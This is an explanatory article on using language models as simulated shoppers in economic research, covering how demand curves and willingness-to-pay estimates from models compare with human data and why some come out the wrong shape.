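# Language-model agents as consumers in economic experiments

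## What does it mean to use a language model as an economic subject?

A language model is a computer program that learns from a very large body of text to predict which words come next. Since about 2022, economists, psychologists and market researchers have used these programs in place of human subjects. They give the model a short description of an imaginary person, along with some prices or a budget, and record its answers. The plainest names for these stand-ins are "simulated subject" and "agent."

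Much of the appeal of using a language model as an economic subject is that it saves money and time. *Using GPT for Market Research* (Israeli, Brand and Ngwe, 2024) reports that 10,800 simulated answers cost $3 and took 35 minutes, compared with at least a dollar and five minutes for each human participant. By early 2026, the literature included thousands of experiments across the social sciences, according to *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents* (Horton, Filippas and Manning, 2026). Consumer choice is a natural place to test the idea because economic theory makes unusually definite predictions about it. Consumers should buy less of a good when its price rises, value each extra unit less than the last, and divide a budget consistently.

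### One prompt, many draws

A researcher might give the model this prompt, shortened from one that Israeli and colleagues used: "You earn $70,000 a year and are shopping for toothpaste. Colgate costs $3, Crest costs $4, and you may also buy neither. Which do you buy?" The income is the persona, the description of a person that the researcher puts in the prompt. Other studies add age, politics or shopping habits.

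The researcher then sends the same prompt a few hundred times and treats each answer as a random draw. When Israeli and colleagues asked about laptops, some answers from text-davinci-003, a since-retired OpenAI model, named a purchase and gave a reason. Others declined to buy, and the reason given in one was saving up for a better processor and more memory. A script records the choice in each answer, and if 55 answers in 100 name Colgate, the researcher reads that as a 55% share among shoppers with that income. Israeli and colleagues repeated this at Colgate prices between $2 and $6 while holding Crest at $4, and the resulting shares trace out a demand curve.

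A language model can give different answers to the same prompt because of a setting called temperature. The model assigns a probability to each possible continuation of the text. At temperature zero it always returns the most likely answer, so repeated draws would be identical. At higher temperatures it samples, so less likely answers also appear. In *Using LLMs for Market Research*, Brand, Israeli and Ngwe (2025) kept the default temperature of 1.0. They began with 300 draws for each pair of products and reduced this to 50 after finding that smaller samples gave consistent results.

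Treating draws as people is the weakest step. The draws all come from one model answering one prompt, and nothing in the procedure guarantees that they vary as shoppers do. Brand and colleagues acknowledge this and leave open how random sampling from a model relates to random sampling of people. An experiment by Horton and colleagues suggests how large the gap can be. They asked GPT-4, at temperature 1, whether a shop acts fairly when it raises the price of snow shovels after a storm. They varied the new price and the persona's political views, and drew 100 answers for each of the 24 combinations. In about half of the combinations, all 100 answers were the same. A hundred real people who shared only a political label would be unlikely to agree so completely.

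More recent designs try to add variety by hand. Huang and Wang (2026), in *LLM-Powered Virtual Population for Demand Simulation and Pricing*, built 50 personas from the purchase records of the clothing retailer H&M, grouping customers by age, how often they buy, what they usually pay and what they mostly buy. They showed GPT-5-mini a product's photograph, its description and a list of prices, and asked for the probability that each persona would buy at each price. They then added a persona who never buys anything and weighted the personas so that the mixture fitted past sales. Researchers can also build a "digital twin" by giving a model one person's earlier survey answers or interview transcripts and asking it to predict that person's responses. Sampling answers from a model may itself become unnecessary. Saxena, Caccioli and del Rio-Chanona (2026), in *Decision Models as Scalable Economic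 Surrogates that Capture Human Variation*, tested decision models, a newer kind of AI system that returns a probability for every option on a fixed list in one pass.

### Why a model of text might be a model of buyers

The best-known argument for using a language model as an economic subject comes from Horton and colleagues, who first circulated it in 2023 with results from GPT-3 and revised it in February 2026 with dozens of newer models. Economists' theories feature an artificial person, *Homo economicus*, who has preferences, information and a budget and always makes the best available choice. The theorist changes the circumstances and works out what this person would do. Horton and colleagues propose using a language model in the same way and call it *Homo silicus*. The researcher gives it preferences and a budget in ordinary words, puts it in a situation, and runs the model instead of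 working out the choice with algebra. Neither *Homo economicus* nor *Homo silicus* accurately describes a real person, and Horton and colleagues argue that both should be judged by whether they are useful.

A language model could learn about buyers from the published social science in its training data, including the theory of demand and the evidence on diminishing returns to consumption. It could also learn from everything else people write, such as reviews, haggling, advice on what to buy, and complaints about rising prices. The idea that people like lower prices and larger quantities appears in economics textbooks, but Horton and colleagues also find it in the Book of Amos, where the prophet denounces merchants who shrink the measure and raise the price. Developers then train the model further to follow instructions, which is why it will take on a persona given in a prompt. Brand and colleagues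 argue more narrowly that if a model predicts well how people respond in enough contexts, its answers to a survey should partly reflect the preferences of the consumers who wrote the text.

People who write about a purchase often leave out the price and almost always leave out their income, so Brand and colleagues considered it an open question whether a model would refuse a $100 candy bar. The text that models are trained on also records what people say, and economists have long trusted what people do over what they say. Horton and colleagues answer that much of this text shows people reasoning about real decisions or recording ones they have made. This is fair, but it does not make the writers a representative sample of buyers, as Horton and colleagues acknowledge.

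The other worry is that a model may behave as textbooks predict because it was trained on them. Horton and colleagues gave GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3 70B and DeepSeek a set of published games in which one player chooses how to split money with another. The original study was almost certainly in the training data, yet without a persona the models' choices were quite different from those of the human players, so the models were not simply repeating the results. The fit improved only when the researchers mixed three personas (one that cares about equality, one about the total payoff, and one about its own payoff) in proportions that matched human choices in these games. In a separate group of two-stage games, this mixture roughly halved the average squared error, from 0.182 to 0.094.

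The concern that a model is only repeating economics from its training data is harder to dismiss for consumer behaviour than for games, because "demand falls when price rises" is probably among the most repeated statements in economics. A simulated shopper that buys less at a higher price could have learned this from shoppers' behaviour or from lecture notes. The size of the response is better evidence that the model reflects how people shop, because textbooks don't list how much less toothpaste people buy when it costs fifty cents more.

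Horton and colleagues recommend using such experiments to try out designs and hypotheses cheaply, then confirming the results with human subjects. They do not claim that the experiments settle questions about people, and researchers disagree about how far the method can be trusted beyond this preliminary use. Horton and colleagues disclose a financial interest in Expected Parrot, the company through which they share their simulation code.

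### Prediction, study and delegation

Three projects with different standards of success use nearly the same prompts, and discussions of them often run together.

Most economists and market researchers in this field use language models as instruments for predicting human behavior. A model works if its answers match what human subjects do.

Other studies examine the model itself. *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (2026) infers from repeated choices between hotel rooms what each model would pay for particular features, then compares these amounts with human estimates from 2015. The amounts are findings about the models, whether or not they resemble human valuations. They also depend heavily on the prompt. A business-traveller persona raised the valuations of every model tested, while Gemini 3.1 Pro seemed to disregard comfort altogether when given a student persona.

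Delegation is different because the agent makes a real purchase for a user. The model is told that it acts for a consumer, not that it is one, which changes only a few words of the prompt. *LLM Consumer Behavior Theory* (Reusens, Goethals and Martens, 2026) treats this as a principal-agent problem, in which someone decides on another's behalf without fully knowing what that person wants and may have different preferences.

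An agent that simulates consumers well can be bad at shopping for them. Suppose that a third of shoppers overlook the cheaper of two identical packets. A forecaster needs simulated shoppers who overlook it a third of the time, but a user who has delegated the shopping wants an agent that never does. Playing a persona faithfully can also reveal what the user is willing to pay. In *When Agents Shop for You*, Alavi and Nozari (2026) had one model shop for headphones on behalf of a described consumer while a second model, reading only the sales conversation, estimated the most that the consumer would pay. When the buyer's instructions described the consumer without giving a budget, the estimates rose almost dollar for dollar with the true amounts (a slope of 1.00). When the instructions gave a numerical budget and told the buyer to keep it secret, the slope was 0.21. The faithful portrayal in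 the first case would be useful to a forecaster, but it would weaken a user's bargaining position.

A perfectly rational agent can be a poor subject when the aim is to predict human behaviour, which is the main concern here. Saxena and colleagues used language models to re-run a field experiment in which applicants for a call-centre job chose between a standard office post and a more flexible one, at varying differences in pay. Between 25 and 30% of the human applicants appeared to choose at random. Even after the researchers corrected for this, the share taking the flexible job changed gradually with the pay gap, because people value flexibility differently. Language models from 2026 instead switched abruptly from one job to the other. A single person with a fixed valuation of flexibility should behave this way, but the pattern misrepresents a population whose valuations vary.

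### Three regularities

The most familiar regularity is that demand falls as price rises. A demand curve gives the quantity bought, or the share of people who buy, at each price with everything else held fixed. It depends on people's willingness to pay, the most each would pay for the product. The buyers at any price are those whose willingness to pay is at least that high. Price elasticity measures how demand responds to price, as the percentage change in quantity for a 1% change in price. If 100 people buy at $4.00 and 95 buy at $4.40, a 10% rise in price has reduced sales by 5%, so the elasticity is −0.5.

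Declining marginal utility means that each additional unit adds less satisfaction than the one before. Someone who would pay $4 for the day's first coffee might pay $2 for a second and 50 cents for a third, so they would buy two if coffee cost $1.50. An extra $100 likewise means more to a poor household than to a rich one.

Consistent budget choice is less intuitive, because no single purchase can violate it. Suppose a shopper with $10 buys four apples and two loaves of bread when apples cost $2 and loaves cost $1, then buys two apples and four loaves when the prices are swapped. Each time, the other basket would have cost only $8. The first purchase implies that the shopper prefers the first basket, and the second implies the opposite, so no stable set of preferences can explain both. The generalized axiom of revealed preference (GARP) formalizes this idea. It checks only whether choices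 are consistent with each other, so a person who spends every budget entirely on bread, whatever the prices, passes.

### Theory and people as yardsticks

Real people follow these patterns only roughly. In a large experiment on budget choices, *Who Is (More) Rational?*, Choi, Kariv and colleagues (2014) found that consistency varied markedly within and between social groups, and that a one-standard-deviation increase in consistency was associated with 15 to 19% more household wealth. A simulated population in which everyone was perfectly consistent would miss that variation. There is surprisingly little direct evidence of declining marginal value in people. In *A Test of Diminishing Marginal Value*, Horowitz, List and McConnell (2007) observed that economists had rarely verified it directly, although it is central to their thinking, and ran experiments on many groups of subjects to do so.

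A researcher can compare a simulated subject with economic theory or with people, and the two comparisons may give different results. Theory predicts that demand curves slope downwards, with rare exceptions, but not how steeply. An agent with an elasticity of −0.2 and one with −5 are both consistent with this prediction, and only human data can show which is realistic.

Comparing a simulation with theory, though, costs less than comparing it with human data. Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026), in *This human study did not involve human subjects*, find that researchers often take agreement with theory as evidence of a good simulation, even though models frequently conform to theory more closely than people do. One review, *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* (2025), describes a model that predicted most simulated participants would get all ten questions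 on a test right. According to *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (2026), language models come closer than people to the theoretical equilibrium in guessing games, but they also split money more fairly and cooperate more often than people do. These differences have persisted across model generations and styles of prompting.

A forecasting experiment in *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025) compares GPT-4 with both rational behavior and human behavior. It measures how strongly a forecaster reacts to each new observation, from 0 (ignoring it) to 1 (adopting it completely). In a stable environment, the rational reaction is 0. People reacted at 0.59 and GPT-4 at 0.164, so the model was much closer to theory than to people. In an unstable environment, the rational reaction is 0.94. People came close at 0.89, but GPT-4 was far below both at 0.331.

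## Do simulated shoppers buy less when the price rises, and by a realistic amount?

Simulated shoppers usually buy less when the price rises, as long as the model compares the options at all and the prompt gives it a reason to take money into account. Getting the size of the drop right is far harder. In 2023, a language model's valuation of fluoride in toothpaste was within 13 cents of the value from a human survey. A year later, a newer model's valuation was more than three times what people would pay.

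### The first demand curves

Israeli and colleagues ran the first direct tests in 2023, on text-davinci-003. In their simplest prompt, they described a customer earning $70,000 who sees a Surface Laptop 3, gave its price and specifications, and asked whether the customer had bought a laptop. They varied the price between $750 and $1,250. The share of responses reporting a purchase generally fell as the price rose, and some of the responses reporting no purchase gave the price as the reason.

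They then added a rival, a MacBook Air with nearly the same specifications at a fixed $999. The Surface still lost share as its price rose, but the MacBook's price acted as a reference point, and the answers showed a brand preference that the specifications could not explain. The model also tended to choose whichever laptop the prompt listed first. Brand and colleagues later dealt with this by putting each product first in half of the draws. The laptop test gave similar results on GPT-3.5 Turbo.

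In the toothpaste test described earlier, the model treated Colgate and Crest as closer substitutes than it did the two laptops, and each further change in Colgate's price had less effect. The model chose Crest more often than Colgate when their prices were equal, and it did not always choose Colgate even when Colgate was much cheaper. American shoppers in a study of the same products also preferred Crest, but only slightly (34.7% against 33%).

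The wording of the final question affects what these curves measure. When the prompt ended "Which laptop, if any, did you purchase?", only a handful of simulated shoppers bought nothing. Many more bought nothing when it ended "Did you purchase a laptop? If so, which one?" Among those who did buy, the split between brands was similar under both wordings. Both tests with a rival used the first wording, so their curves probably show shoppers switching brands, and very few of the shoppers who would buy nothing after a price rise in a real shop.

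Israeli and colleagues ran the two-laptop test with incomes of $50,000 and $120,000. As expected, the richer customer was less sensitive to price, Israeli explained in MIT Sloan Management Review's *Marketing With Generative AI*. With GPT-3.5 Turbo, this effect later became too strong, and customers earning over $150,000 were more likely to buy a laptop when its price was higher. A later section covers whether a persona's income makes the model choose as people with that income do.

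The last of these tests added a sentence to the toothpaste prompt saying that the customer had bought Colgate last time, stated either as a fact or as something the customer said. The model became much more likely to choose Colgate. Economists call this effect of past purchases state dependence, and real shoppers show it too, because habits form and trying a new brand takes effort. But the model may have favoured Colgate simply because the prompt mentioned it twice, and the experiment can't separate that effect from habit.

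### Price response in newer models

*PriceBench* (Kireyev, 2026) provides the broadest recent evidence on whether models buy less as prices rise. Kireyev had 28 models from eight providers book hotel rooms as agents for a user, without a persona. Each task offered two or three rooms from a pool of 179 real New York hotels, and Kireyev varied the prices and repeated every task with the options in a different order. Five of the smaller models picked the first room on the list 88 to 100% of the time, so their choices don't show how they respond to price. Two more ignored price. The other 21 all booked a room less often as its price rose.

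The models varied widely in how strongly they responded to price. On Kireyev's measure, the most price-sensitive model, GPT-5.4, responded about 17 times as strongly as the least sensitive, Qwen3 30B-A3B. On identical two-room tasks, GPT-5.4 booked rooms at an average of $247 a night and Phi-4 Mini at $393. For about half the models, a $20 cut had the same effect on a $100 room as on an $800 one. The other half responded to the percentage discount, so a $20 cut had a much larger effect on the $100 room.

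Price can also have no detectable effect on the choices of models that read images. In *Seeing Like a Shopper*, Kim, Baek and Lee (2026) showed Claude Haiku 5.5, Qwen3.8-Flash and GPT-6 Luna rendered images of a shop shelf holding 12 products, with price tags at 0.8, 1 or 1.25 times the list price, and asked them to choose a product. The models could read the tags, since they found the product at a given price on 99 to 100% of shelves when asked. But when the prompt described an ordinary shopper, their price elasticities were +0.05, +0.08 and +0.36, none of them distinguishable from zero. When it described a shopper on a budget, the elasticities were −2.69, −2.28 and −5.64.

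This result changes how to read the 2023 curves. Every prompt behind them stated an income, which may have been enough to make the model consider price. Telling a model that it is a budget shopper also more or less tells it to respond to price. The downward slope then shows that the model can act like a budget shopper, but not whether it would buy less at higher prices without being prompted to.

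### How choices become dollar amounts

To judge whether the price response is realistic in size, researchers usually compare simulated and human shoppers' willingness to pay for a single feature. They usually measure it with a conjoint study, in which people choose repeatedly between products that differ in price and features. Few shoppers could say how many dollars fluoride in toothpaste is worth to them, but researchers can estimate it from their choices.

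The logit model is the standard tool for analyzing those choices. It scores each option by adding points for attractive features and subtracting points for price, then converts the scores into shares. Suppose fluoride adds 1.5 points and each dollar of price subtracts 0.5. A tube with fluoride at $4 scores 1.5 − 2 = −0.5, an otherwise identical tube without fluoride at $2 scores −1, and buying nothing scores 0. The model raises e (about 2.718) to the power of each score, which gives 0.61, 0.37 and 1. Each option's share is its portion of the total, so 31% of shoppers buy the fluoride tube, 19% buy the plain one, and just over half buy nothing.

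If the fluoride tube's price rises to $5, both tubes score −1 and sell equally well, although the fluoride tube costs $3 more. That $3 is the willingness to pay for fluoride. It equals the fluoride coefficient divided by the size of the price coefficient, or 1.5 / 0.5 = 3. In a real study, the researcher starts from the observed choices and finds the coefficients that fit them best.

Israeli and colleagues tested text-davinci-003 in March 2023. They offered it Colgate and Crest toothpaste at $0.99, $1.99 or $2.99, each with or without fluoride, in 36 combinations. The coefficients were 1.647 for fluoride and −0.484 for price, which implies a willingness to pay $3.40 for fluoride. Fong, Guo and Rao (2023) had estimated $3.27 from a conjoint study of 401 people, and their estimates also matched real market shares. The model could not have memorised the answer, because its training data ended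 before the human results came out.

This is the best-known result in the field, but other results from the same experiment are weaker. For deodorant, the model would pay $0.91 to avoid aluminium, less than half the human figure of $1.97. The fluoride figure also depended on the method. When Brand and colleagues asked text-davinci-003 directly how much more it would pay for toothpaste with fluoride, the median answer was $1.00. When they drew one demand curve for Colgate with fluoride and one for Colgate without, the price gap between the curves was $1.19. They reasonably judged both methods inferior to the conjoint design, which has a long record with human subjects. Still, the model's answers to what is in effect one question ranged from $1.00 to $3.40, and only the human survey showed which was realistic.

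### Checks against new human surveys

In April 2024, Brand and colleagues surveyed about 300 Americans for each of five conjoint studies of toothpaste, laptops and tablets, and asked GPT-3.5 Turbo nearly identical questions. They report the comparison in the October 2025 version of their paper.

The match between GPT-3.5 Turbo's and people's valuations of fluoride did not hold in two new studies, which used longer questions that also varied the flavour and let both tubes come from the same brand. On the original toothpaste design, the model's valuation was $4.42, or $4.95 when the prompt left out the customer's income. It rose to $8.20 in one new study and $9.30 in the other. The human surveys gave $2.60 and $2.90, which were close to people's valuation on the original design.

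The model did better on laptops, where it ranked storage and memory correctly and was willing to pay 64 to 90% of what people would pay for them. But it put a negative value on the MacBook brand, for which people would pay extra, and on a larger screen, which people also wanted. The screen result came partly from the survey's design, which offered only 13 and 15 inches. A follow-up test found that GPT-3.5 Turbo preferred 13-inch screens to anything smaller or larger. For tablets, the model overstated the value of storage, memory and screen size by 70 to 312%.

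New features produced some of the largest errors. GPT-3.5 Turbo valued a built-in laptop projector at $1,074, more than three times the human valuation. It also placed a positive value on pancake-flavoured and cucumber-flavoured toothpaste, while people disliked both and would have needed a discount of about $7 to accept pancake over mint. In some simulated answers, the customer wanted to try the new flavours, and in a few, the customer bought neither tube because neither had a new flavour. A company testing an unusual idea on such a sample would likely overestimate demand.

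More draws would not have fixed these problems. The projector estimate used almost 3.5 million simulated choices, and a random 1% of them gave $1,075. Repeating a prompt measures the model's answer very precisely but does not bring it closer to the human one. The standard errors that statistical software reports for such estimates are calculated as if each draw were a separate shopper, so the amounts look much more certain than they are.

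Brand and colleagues also ran one laptop study on OpenAI's GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and two sizes of Meta's Llama 3. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o came closest to the human survey. The smaller Llama model gave amounts that were far too low, and the Claude models' answers implied a far higher value for the MacBook brand than people's did. GPT-4o's answers, unlike GPT-3.5 Turbo's, favored the larger screen, and they implied a value of about $333 for the projector, close to the human figure. The only evidence here that newer models might do better comes from one product category. Further training on human survey answers also removed several of the errors within a category, as a later section describes.

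Brand and colleagues have become more cautious about their estimates. In the October 2025 abstract, they called them "realistic and comparable to estimates from human studies". In the April 2026 revision, they call them sometimes comparable but "often inaccurate and in some cases wrong-signed", and recommend language models as a supplement to human studies, not a substitute. The change seems right, because the pilot's 13-cent gap was one outcome among many, and the others ranged from close to badly wrong, with no way to tell in advance which would be accurate.

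### Hotel rooms

*Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* tests more recent models on hotel rooms. It copies a survey of guests at a Hong Kong hotel, who chose between rooms that differed in view, floor, extras and price. The researchers generated 240 pairs of rooms priced from HK$1,600 to HK$3,200 a night, asked each model to choose from each pair at temperature zero, and fitted a logit model to the choices. The table gives the willingness to pay in Hong Kong dollars when the prompt included no information about the guest.

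| Feature | Llama 3.3 70B | GPT-4o | Gemini 3 Pro | Guests, 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harbour view | 511 | 116 | 241 | 771 |
| Each higher floor | 8 | 11 | 18 | 22 |
| Hotel club access | 1,874 | 1,349 | 721 | 437 |
| Wine and beer in the free minibar | 325 | 304 | 68 | 226 |
| Guest smartphone | 1,287 | 377 | 12 | 164 |
| Free cancellation | 1,616 | 712 | 378 | 122 |

All three models undervalued the view and overvalued club access and free cancellation, in whichever order the two rooms appeared. The individual amounts were less stable. Swapping the order lowered Llama's figure for the view from 511 to 193 and raised Gemini's figure for the smartphone from 12 to 160.

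Part of the club's overvaluation came from how the prompt described it. Club access was the only feature the prompt explained, in a sentence that mentioned breakfast and evening cocktails in a panoramic restaurant. Without that sentence, Llama's willingness to pay fell from HK$1,874 to HK$864, still about twice the human figure. A survey designer could therefore easily inflate a new feature's value by accidentally describing it more fully than the old ones.

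The business-traveller persona, whose company was paying for a comfortable stay, moved the amounts much further. Gemini's figure for club access reached HK$14,162, against HK$513 for real business travellers. The amounts become this large because the logit calculation of willingness to pay divides by the price coefficient, which is near zero for an agent that hardly responds to price. With the budget-minded student persona, Gemini always took the cheaper room, and the other two models did so more than 95% of the time. Human leisure travellers, only some of whom are students, would still pay HK$726 for a harbour view. The closest match to human guests came from showing the model three earlier choices in which the user had taken the cheaper room.

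The human data are also an imperfect benchmark. They come from one hotel a decade ago, when a free smartphone with data was worth more to a traveller than it is now. Adjusting the 2015 amounts for inflation raises them by about 18% and changes none of the main comparisons. The prompt also told the model to decide on behalf of a user, whereas the human subjects chose for themselves, so the experiment tells us more about how models book for users than about how well they simulate guests.

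Even so, the overvaluation of comfort and quality fits what Kireyev found in New York. Kireyev estimated how much extra a model would pay for one more point on a ten-point review score, at a rate of $250 a night. Among the 20 models with reliable estimates, the amount ranged from $68 for Gemma2 9B to $1,071 for Phi-4 Mini, and Kireyev reports that the models valued quality above the range documented for human bookers. Within one family, the amounts were $107 for GPT-5.4, $222 for GPT-5.4 Mini and $500 for GPT-5.4 Nano. The dollar amounts changed with the format of the list, but the ranking of the models held.

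### Elasticities against real sales

A model can match human willingness to pay for a feature and still be wrong about how many customers a price rise would lose, because willingness to pay is the ratio of the feature's coefficient to the price coefficient. Suppose both coefficients in the toothpaste example double, so that fluoride adds 3 points and each dollar takes away 1. Fluoride is still worth $3, but the elasticity of the $4 fluoride tube goes from about −1.4 to about −3.0. (In a logit model, elasticity equals the price coefficient times the price times the share of shoppers who chose something else.)

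Two toothpaste experiments from 2023, run on the same model, evidently give different estimates of how steeply demand falls as the price rises. The conjoint study's coefficients, extended to higher prices, imply that about 40% of buyers would choose Colgate at $4.19 over Crest at $4. In the demand-curve experiment, only 9% of the model's responses chose Colgate at those prices. The comparison is rough because the prices lie outside the range of the conjoint study.

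Kim and colleagues made one of the few direct comparisons with elasticities from real sales. They built simulated shoppers from the purchase records of American households and sent them through a virtual store, where they chose products from pictures of the shelves. The shoppers all had budgets and ran on the same three models as the shelf test. When half of the products changed price by 20%, the elasticity was −1.09, compared with −0.70 for items sold at Walmart and −2.62 for the average of many published studies. The simulator also contained a fixed price rule, but the shoppers kept most of their response when the researchers removed it. A "SPECIAL" sign multiplied a product's sales by 1.40, within the range of 1.37 to 1.54 that two American retailers had recorded for displays. Two of the three authors work for a company, Intellicia.

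The simulated elasticity of −1.09 falls between the two human figures, but they are so far apart that this is a lenient test. A 10% price rise would cut sales by about 7% at the Walmart figure, which would raise a shop's revenue, and by about 26% at the published average, which would reduce it. At the simulated figure, revenue would stay almost the same, so a retailer could not use it to choose between the two. In the single-shelf test, the budget-shopper prompts brought Claude Haiku 5.5 and Qwen3.8-Flash close to the published average, while GPT-6 Luna responded more than twice as strongly.

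Simulated demand can also be too high at high prices. *Simulating Respondents, Not Single Questions* (2026) used a survey that asked people how often they bought "little treats" and how much they had recently spent on them. For each price, the researchers counted the monthly purchases of everyone whose recent spending reached that level. At 300 yuan, an unadjusted language model predicted 1.197 purchases per person a month, nearly four times the 0.317 implied by the answers of 97 people held back for testing. Demand at a high price depends on whether the people who spend a lot on each treat also buy often, and a simulation can get frequency and spending about right separately but combine them wrongly.

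## Why do some experiments produce demand curves of the wrong shape?

Shoppers use prices to make inferences about products and shops. Very cheap meat may be close to its expiry date, and a $6 bottle of water is probably on sale somewhere that charges $6 for every bottle. Language models draw similar inferences from the prices in a prompt, so changing the price also changes what the model assumes about the product, the shop and the shopper. The resulting demand curve mixes the effect of the price with the effect of those assumptions. In the best-documented case, simulated shoppers were more likely to buy groceries at a moderate price than to take them for free.

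### The inverted U

*The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior*, which George Gui and Olivier Toubia first circulated in 2023 and revised in November 2025, documents a simulation that produced demand curves of the wrong shape. Gui and Toubia took a leading product from each of 40 grocery categories, such as a 12-pack of Coca-Cola at $8.26 and a pound of baking soda at $1.54, and set 11 prices for each, from zero to twice Walmart's normal price. They showed about 1,000 Americans all 40 products at randomly drawn prices and asked whether they would buy each one. They then gave OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini the same combinations of product and price and drew 50 answers for each, or 22,000 in all.

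The human demand curve slopes down, but the simulated curve is an inverted U, with purchases rising with price at first and falling only at higher prices. In a later test against the same survey, simulated purchase rates differed from human rates by an average of 0.532 (the mean absolute error). This is worse than guessing 50% for every product at every price, which could never be off by more than 0.5.

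The prompt behind this result was blinded. It cast the model as a grocery store customer, named one product and one price, and asked for "purchase" or "not purchase", with no hint that other customers saw other prices. Experimenters normally blind human subjects in the same way so that they don't adjust their answers to what they think the study is about.

The 2023 demand curves for laptops and toothpaste did slope down, perhaps partly because no price tested was close to zero, so the simulated shoppers never had to interpret an offer of a free product.

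### What the model fills in

To find the cause, Gui and Toubia asked the model about details that the prompt had left out. They gave it a product and its price, then asked it to fill in the price of a similar product from another brand, or the number of days until the product expired. A longer prompt had blanks for the shopper's income, household size, grocery budget and past purchases, and for the last price the shopper had seen. Some of the links between these answers were realistic. For example, richer imaginary households had larger grocery budgets. But expiry dates, rivals' prices and purchase history also varied with the price that the researchers had chosen. Random assignment would prevent this in an experiment with people, because changing the price of a carton of milk doesn't change its expiry date.

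If the prompt raises the price of Coca-Cola from $8.26 to $12, the model may assume that the shop is expensive and other colas also cost about $12. The price then no longer looks high, and the simulated shopper buys more often than a real one would. If the prompt lowers the price to $2, the model may assume that other colas are just as cheap, and the simulated shopper buys less often than a real one would. Both assumptions flatten the demand curve. At the lowest prices, the model may treat the price as a sign that something is wrong with the product, which can make the curve slope upward.

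In *Improving Behavioral Alignment in LLM Social Simulations via Context Formation and Navigation*, Kong, Jin and Zhang (2026) repeated the experiment with the larger GPT-4o and asked it to reason in writing before it answered. The curve was again an inverted U. In its written reasoning, the model treated a price of zero as a possible mistake and declined to buy. This explains the far left of the curve. Explaining any rise beyond the first non-zero price would also require one of the other assumptions.

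### Seeing a price and setting a price

Gui and Toubia describe the problem as confusing how often people buy when the price happens to be $2 with how often they buy when someone sets the price to $2.

In an invented example, a shop sells half its yoghurts at $2 and half at $4. Nine in ten of the $2 pots are close to their expiry date, but only one in ten of the $4 pots are. Among shoppers offered a fresh pot, 80% buy at $2 and 60% at $4. Among those offered an old pot, 30% buy at $2 and 10% at $4. The higher price reduces purchases by 20 percentage points for pots of either age, but across all pots 35% of shoppers buy at $2 and 55% at $4, so demand appears to rise with price.

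Someone who sees only prices and sales would conclude that demand rises with price, because 35% of shoppers buy at $2 (0.9 × 30% + 0.1 × 80%) and 55% buy at $4 (0.1 × 10% + 0.9 × 60%). If the shop instead sets each pot's price by coin toss, half the pots at either price are old, and 55% of shoppers buy at $2 and 35% at $4.

In symbols, Y is a purchase and D is the price. P(Y | D = 2) is the chance of a purchase given that the price happens to be $2, which is 0.35 here. P(Y | do(D = 2)) is the chance when someone has set the price to $2, which is 0.55. The "do" notation comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. If u stands for the unstated circumstances, here the age of the pot, then adding up over all values of u gives:

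P(Y | D = d) = Σ P(Y | d, u) × P(u | d)

P(Y | do(D = d)) = Σ P(Y | d, u) × P(u)

The two formulas differ only in the last term, where the first uses the mix of old and fresh pots found at each price and the second uses the mix in the whole shop. A demand curve needs the second. Most of the text language models learn from reflects the first, because shops set prices for reasons and people write about the prices they come across. Gui and Toubia think it plausible that a model will therefore answer the first question unless the prompt asks for the second.

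A way of writing prompts is called ambiguous when it turns two questions with different correct answers into the same prompt. For example, "A pot of yoghurt costs $2. Do you buy it?" could stand for two questions, one with a correct answer of 35% and the other with a correct answer of 55%.

### Adding detail to the prompt

One remedy is to state the missing facts in the prompt. Gui and Toubia had GPT-4o-mini invent 500 shoppers for each product, each with an age, income, occupation, household and other details, and included each description in the prompt before varying the price. This helped only partly. The descriptions specified the shopper, but the model could still make assumptions about the shop.

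For Coca-Cola, Gui and Toubia then also held the shop's conditions constant by adding that a similar product cost $8.26, Coca-Cola's own regular price. The demand curve became a step, with simulated shoppers buying at any price up to $8.26 and refusing at any higher price. Real shoppers don't behave like this, because some never notice the rival's price and others care more about taste. Gui and Toubia attribute the step to focalism, the tendency to give too much weight to whatever a question mentions. People do this too, which can inflate the value of minor features in human conjoint studies.

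Other simulations show signs of the same effect. *From Model Choice to Model Belief* (2025) gave a simulated shopper a choice between Pampers nappies and a rival brand priced at 30 cents. Demand for Pampers barely changed at prices below 30 cents and mostly declined above it, although some shoppers still bought them. In the 2023 toothpaste experiment, Colgate's low share when priced just above Crest may have a similar cause.

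Gui and Toubia also tested how many facts about a shopper to include in the prompt. They compared the simulation with a second human panel, whose members had taken part in a repeat of the pricing study and answered hundreds of questions about themselves. With 14 demographic facts in the prompt, such as age, income and religious attendance, the mean absolute error was 0.225. Adding a score for how readily the person spends money reduced it to 0.097. As they added measures of risk aversion, financial literacy, environmental attitudes and other traits, the error rose to 0.141 with 18 facts, 0.171 with 21 and 0.203 with 25. With all 30 facts, including five personality scores, it was 0.193.

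Gui and Toubia again suggest focalism as the explanation. Shoppers in a shop would ignore most of these traits, but the model gives them weight because the prompt lists them. The test can't establish this, because they added the facts in only one order. The spending score is close to what the study asks about, so it might have helped at any point in the list. The later rise might also come from particular measures. The largest increase, from 0.099 to 0.141, came with risk aversion, which the panel had measured with a choice between a lottery and a sure amount. Whatever the cause, the spending score helped a great deal and the 15 facts added after it did harm.

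A longer prompt can also be more ambiguous. Gui and Toubia give the example of a customer who has just read about sugar and health and now sees regular Coke at $4.99 with a soda tax. The researcher could be studying the price, the article or the sugar content, and the prompt doesn't specify which of these they set and which merely tend to occur together.

### Describing the experiment

Gui and Toubia's preferred remedy is to unblind the prompt. They told the model that each customer saw one price, drawn at random from a stated range with every price equally likely, and did not know about the randomisation. They tested this on GPT models from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4.1, including some reasoning models. Unblinding reduced the mean absolute error by between 1% and more than 60%, and the gains persisted in the newer models.

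The new prompt changed two other things, either of which could account for some of the gain. The blinded version made the model a customer, while the unblinded version made it an expert in predicting what customers do. The range also ran from zero to twice the regular price, so its midpoint revealed the regular price, which the human respondents never saw.

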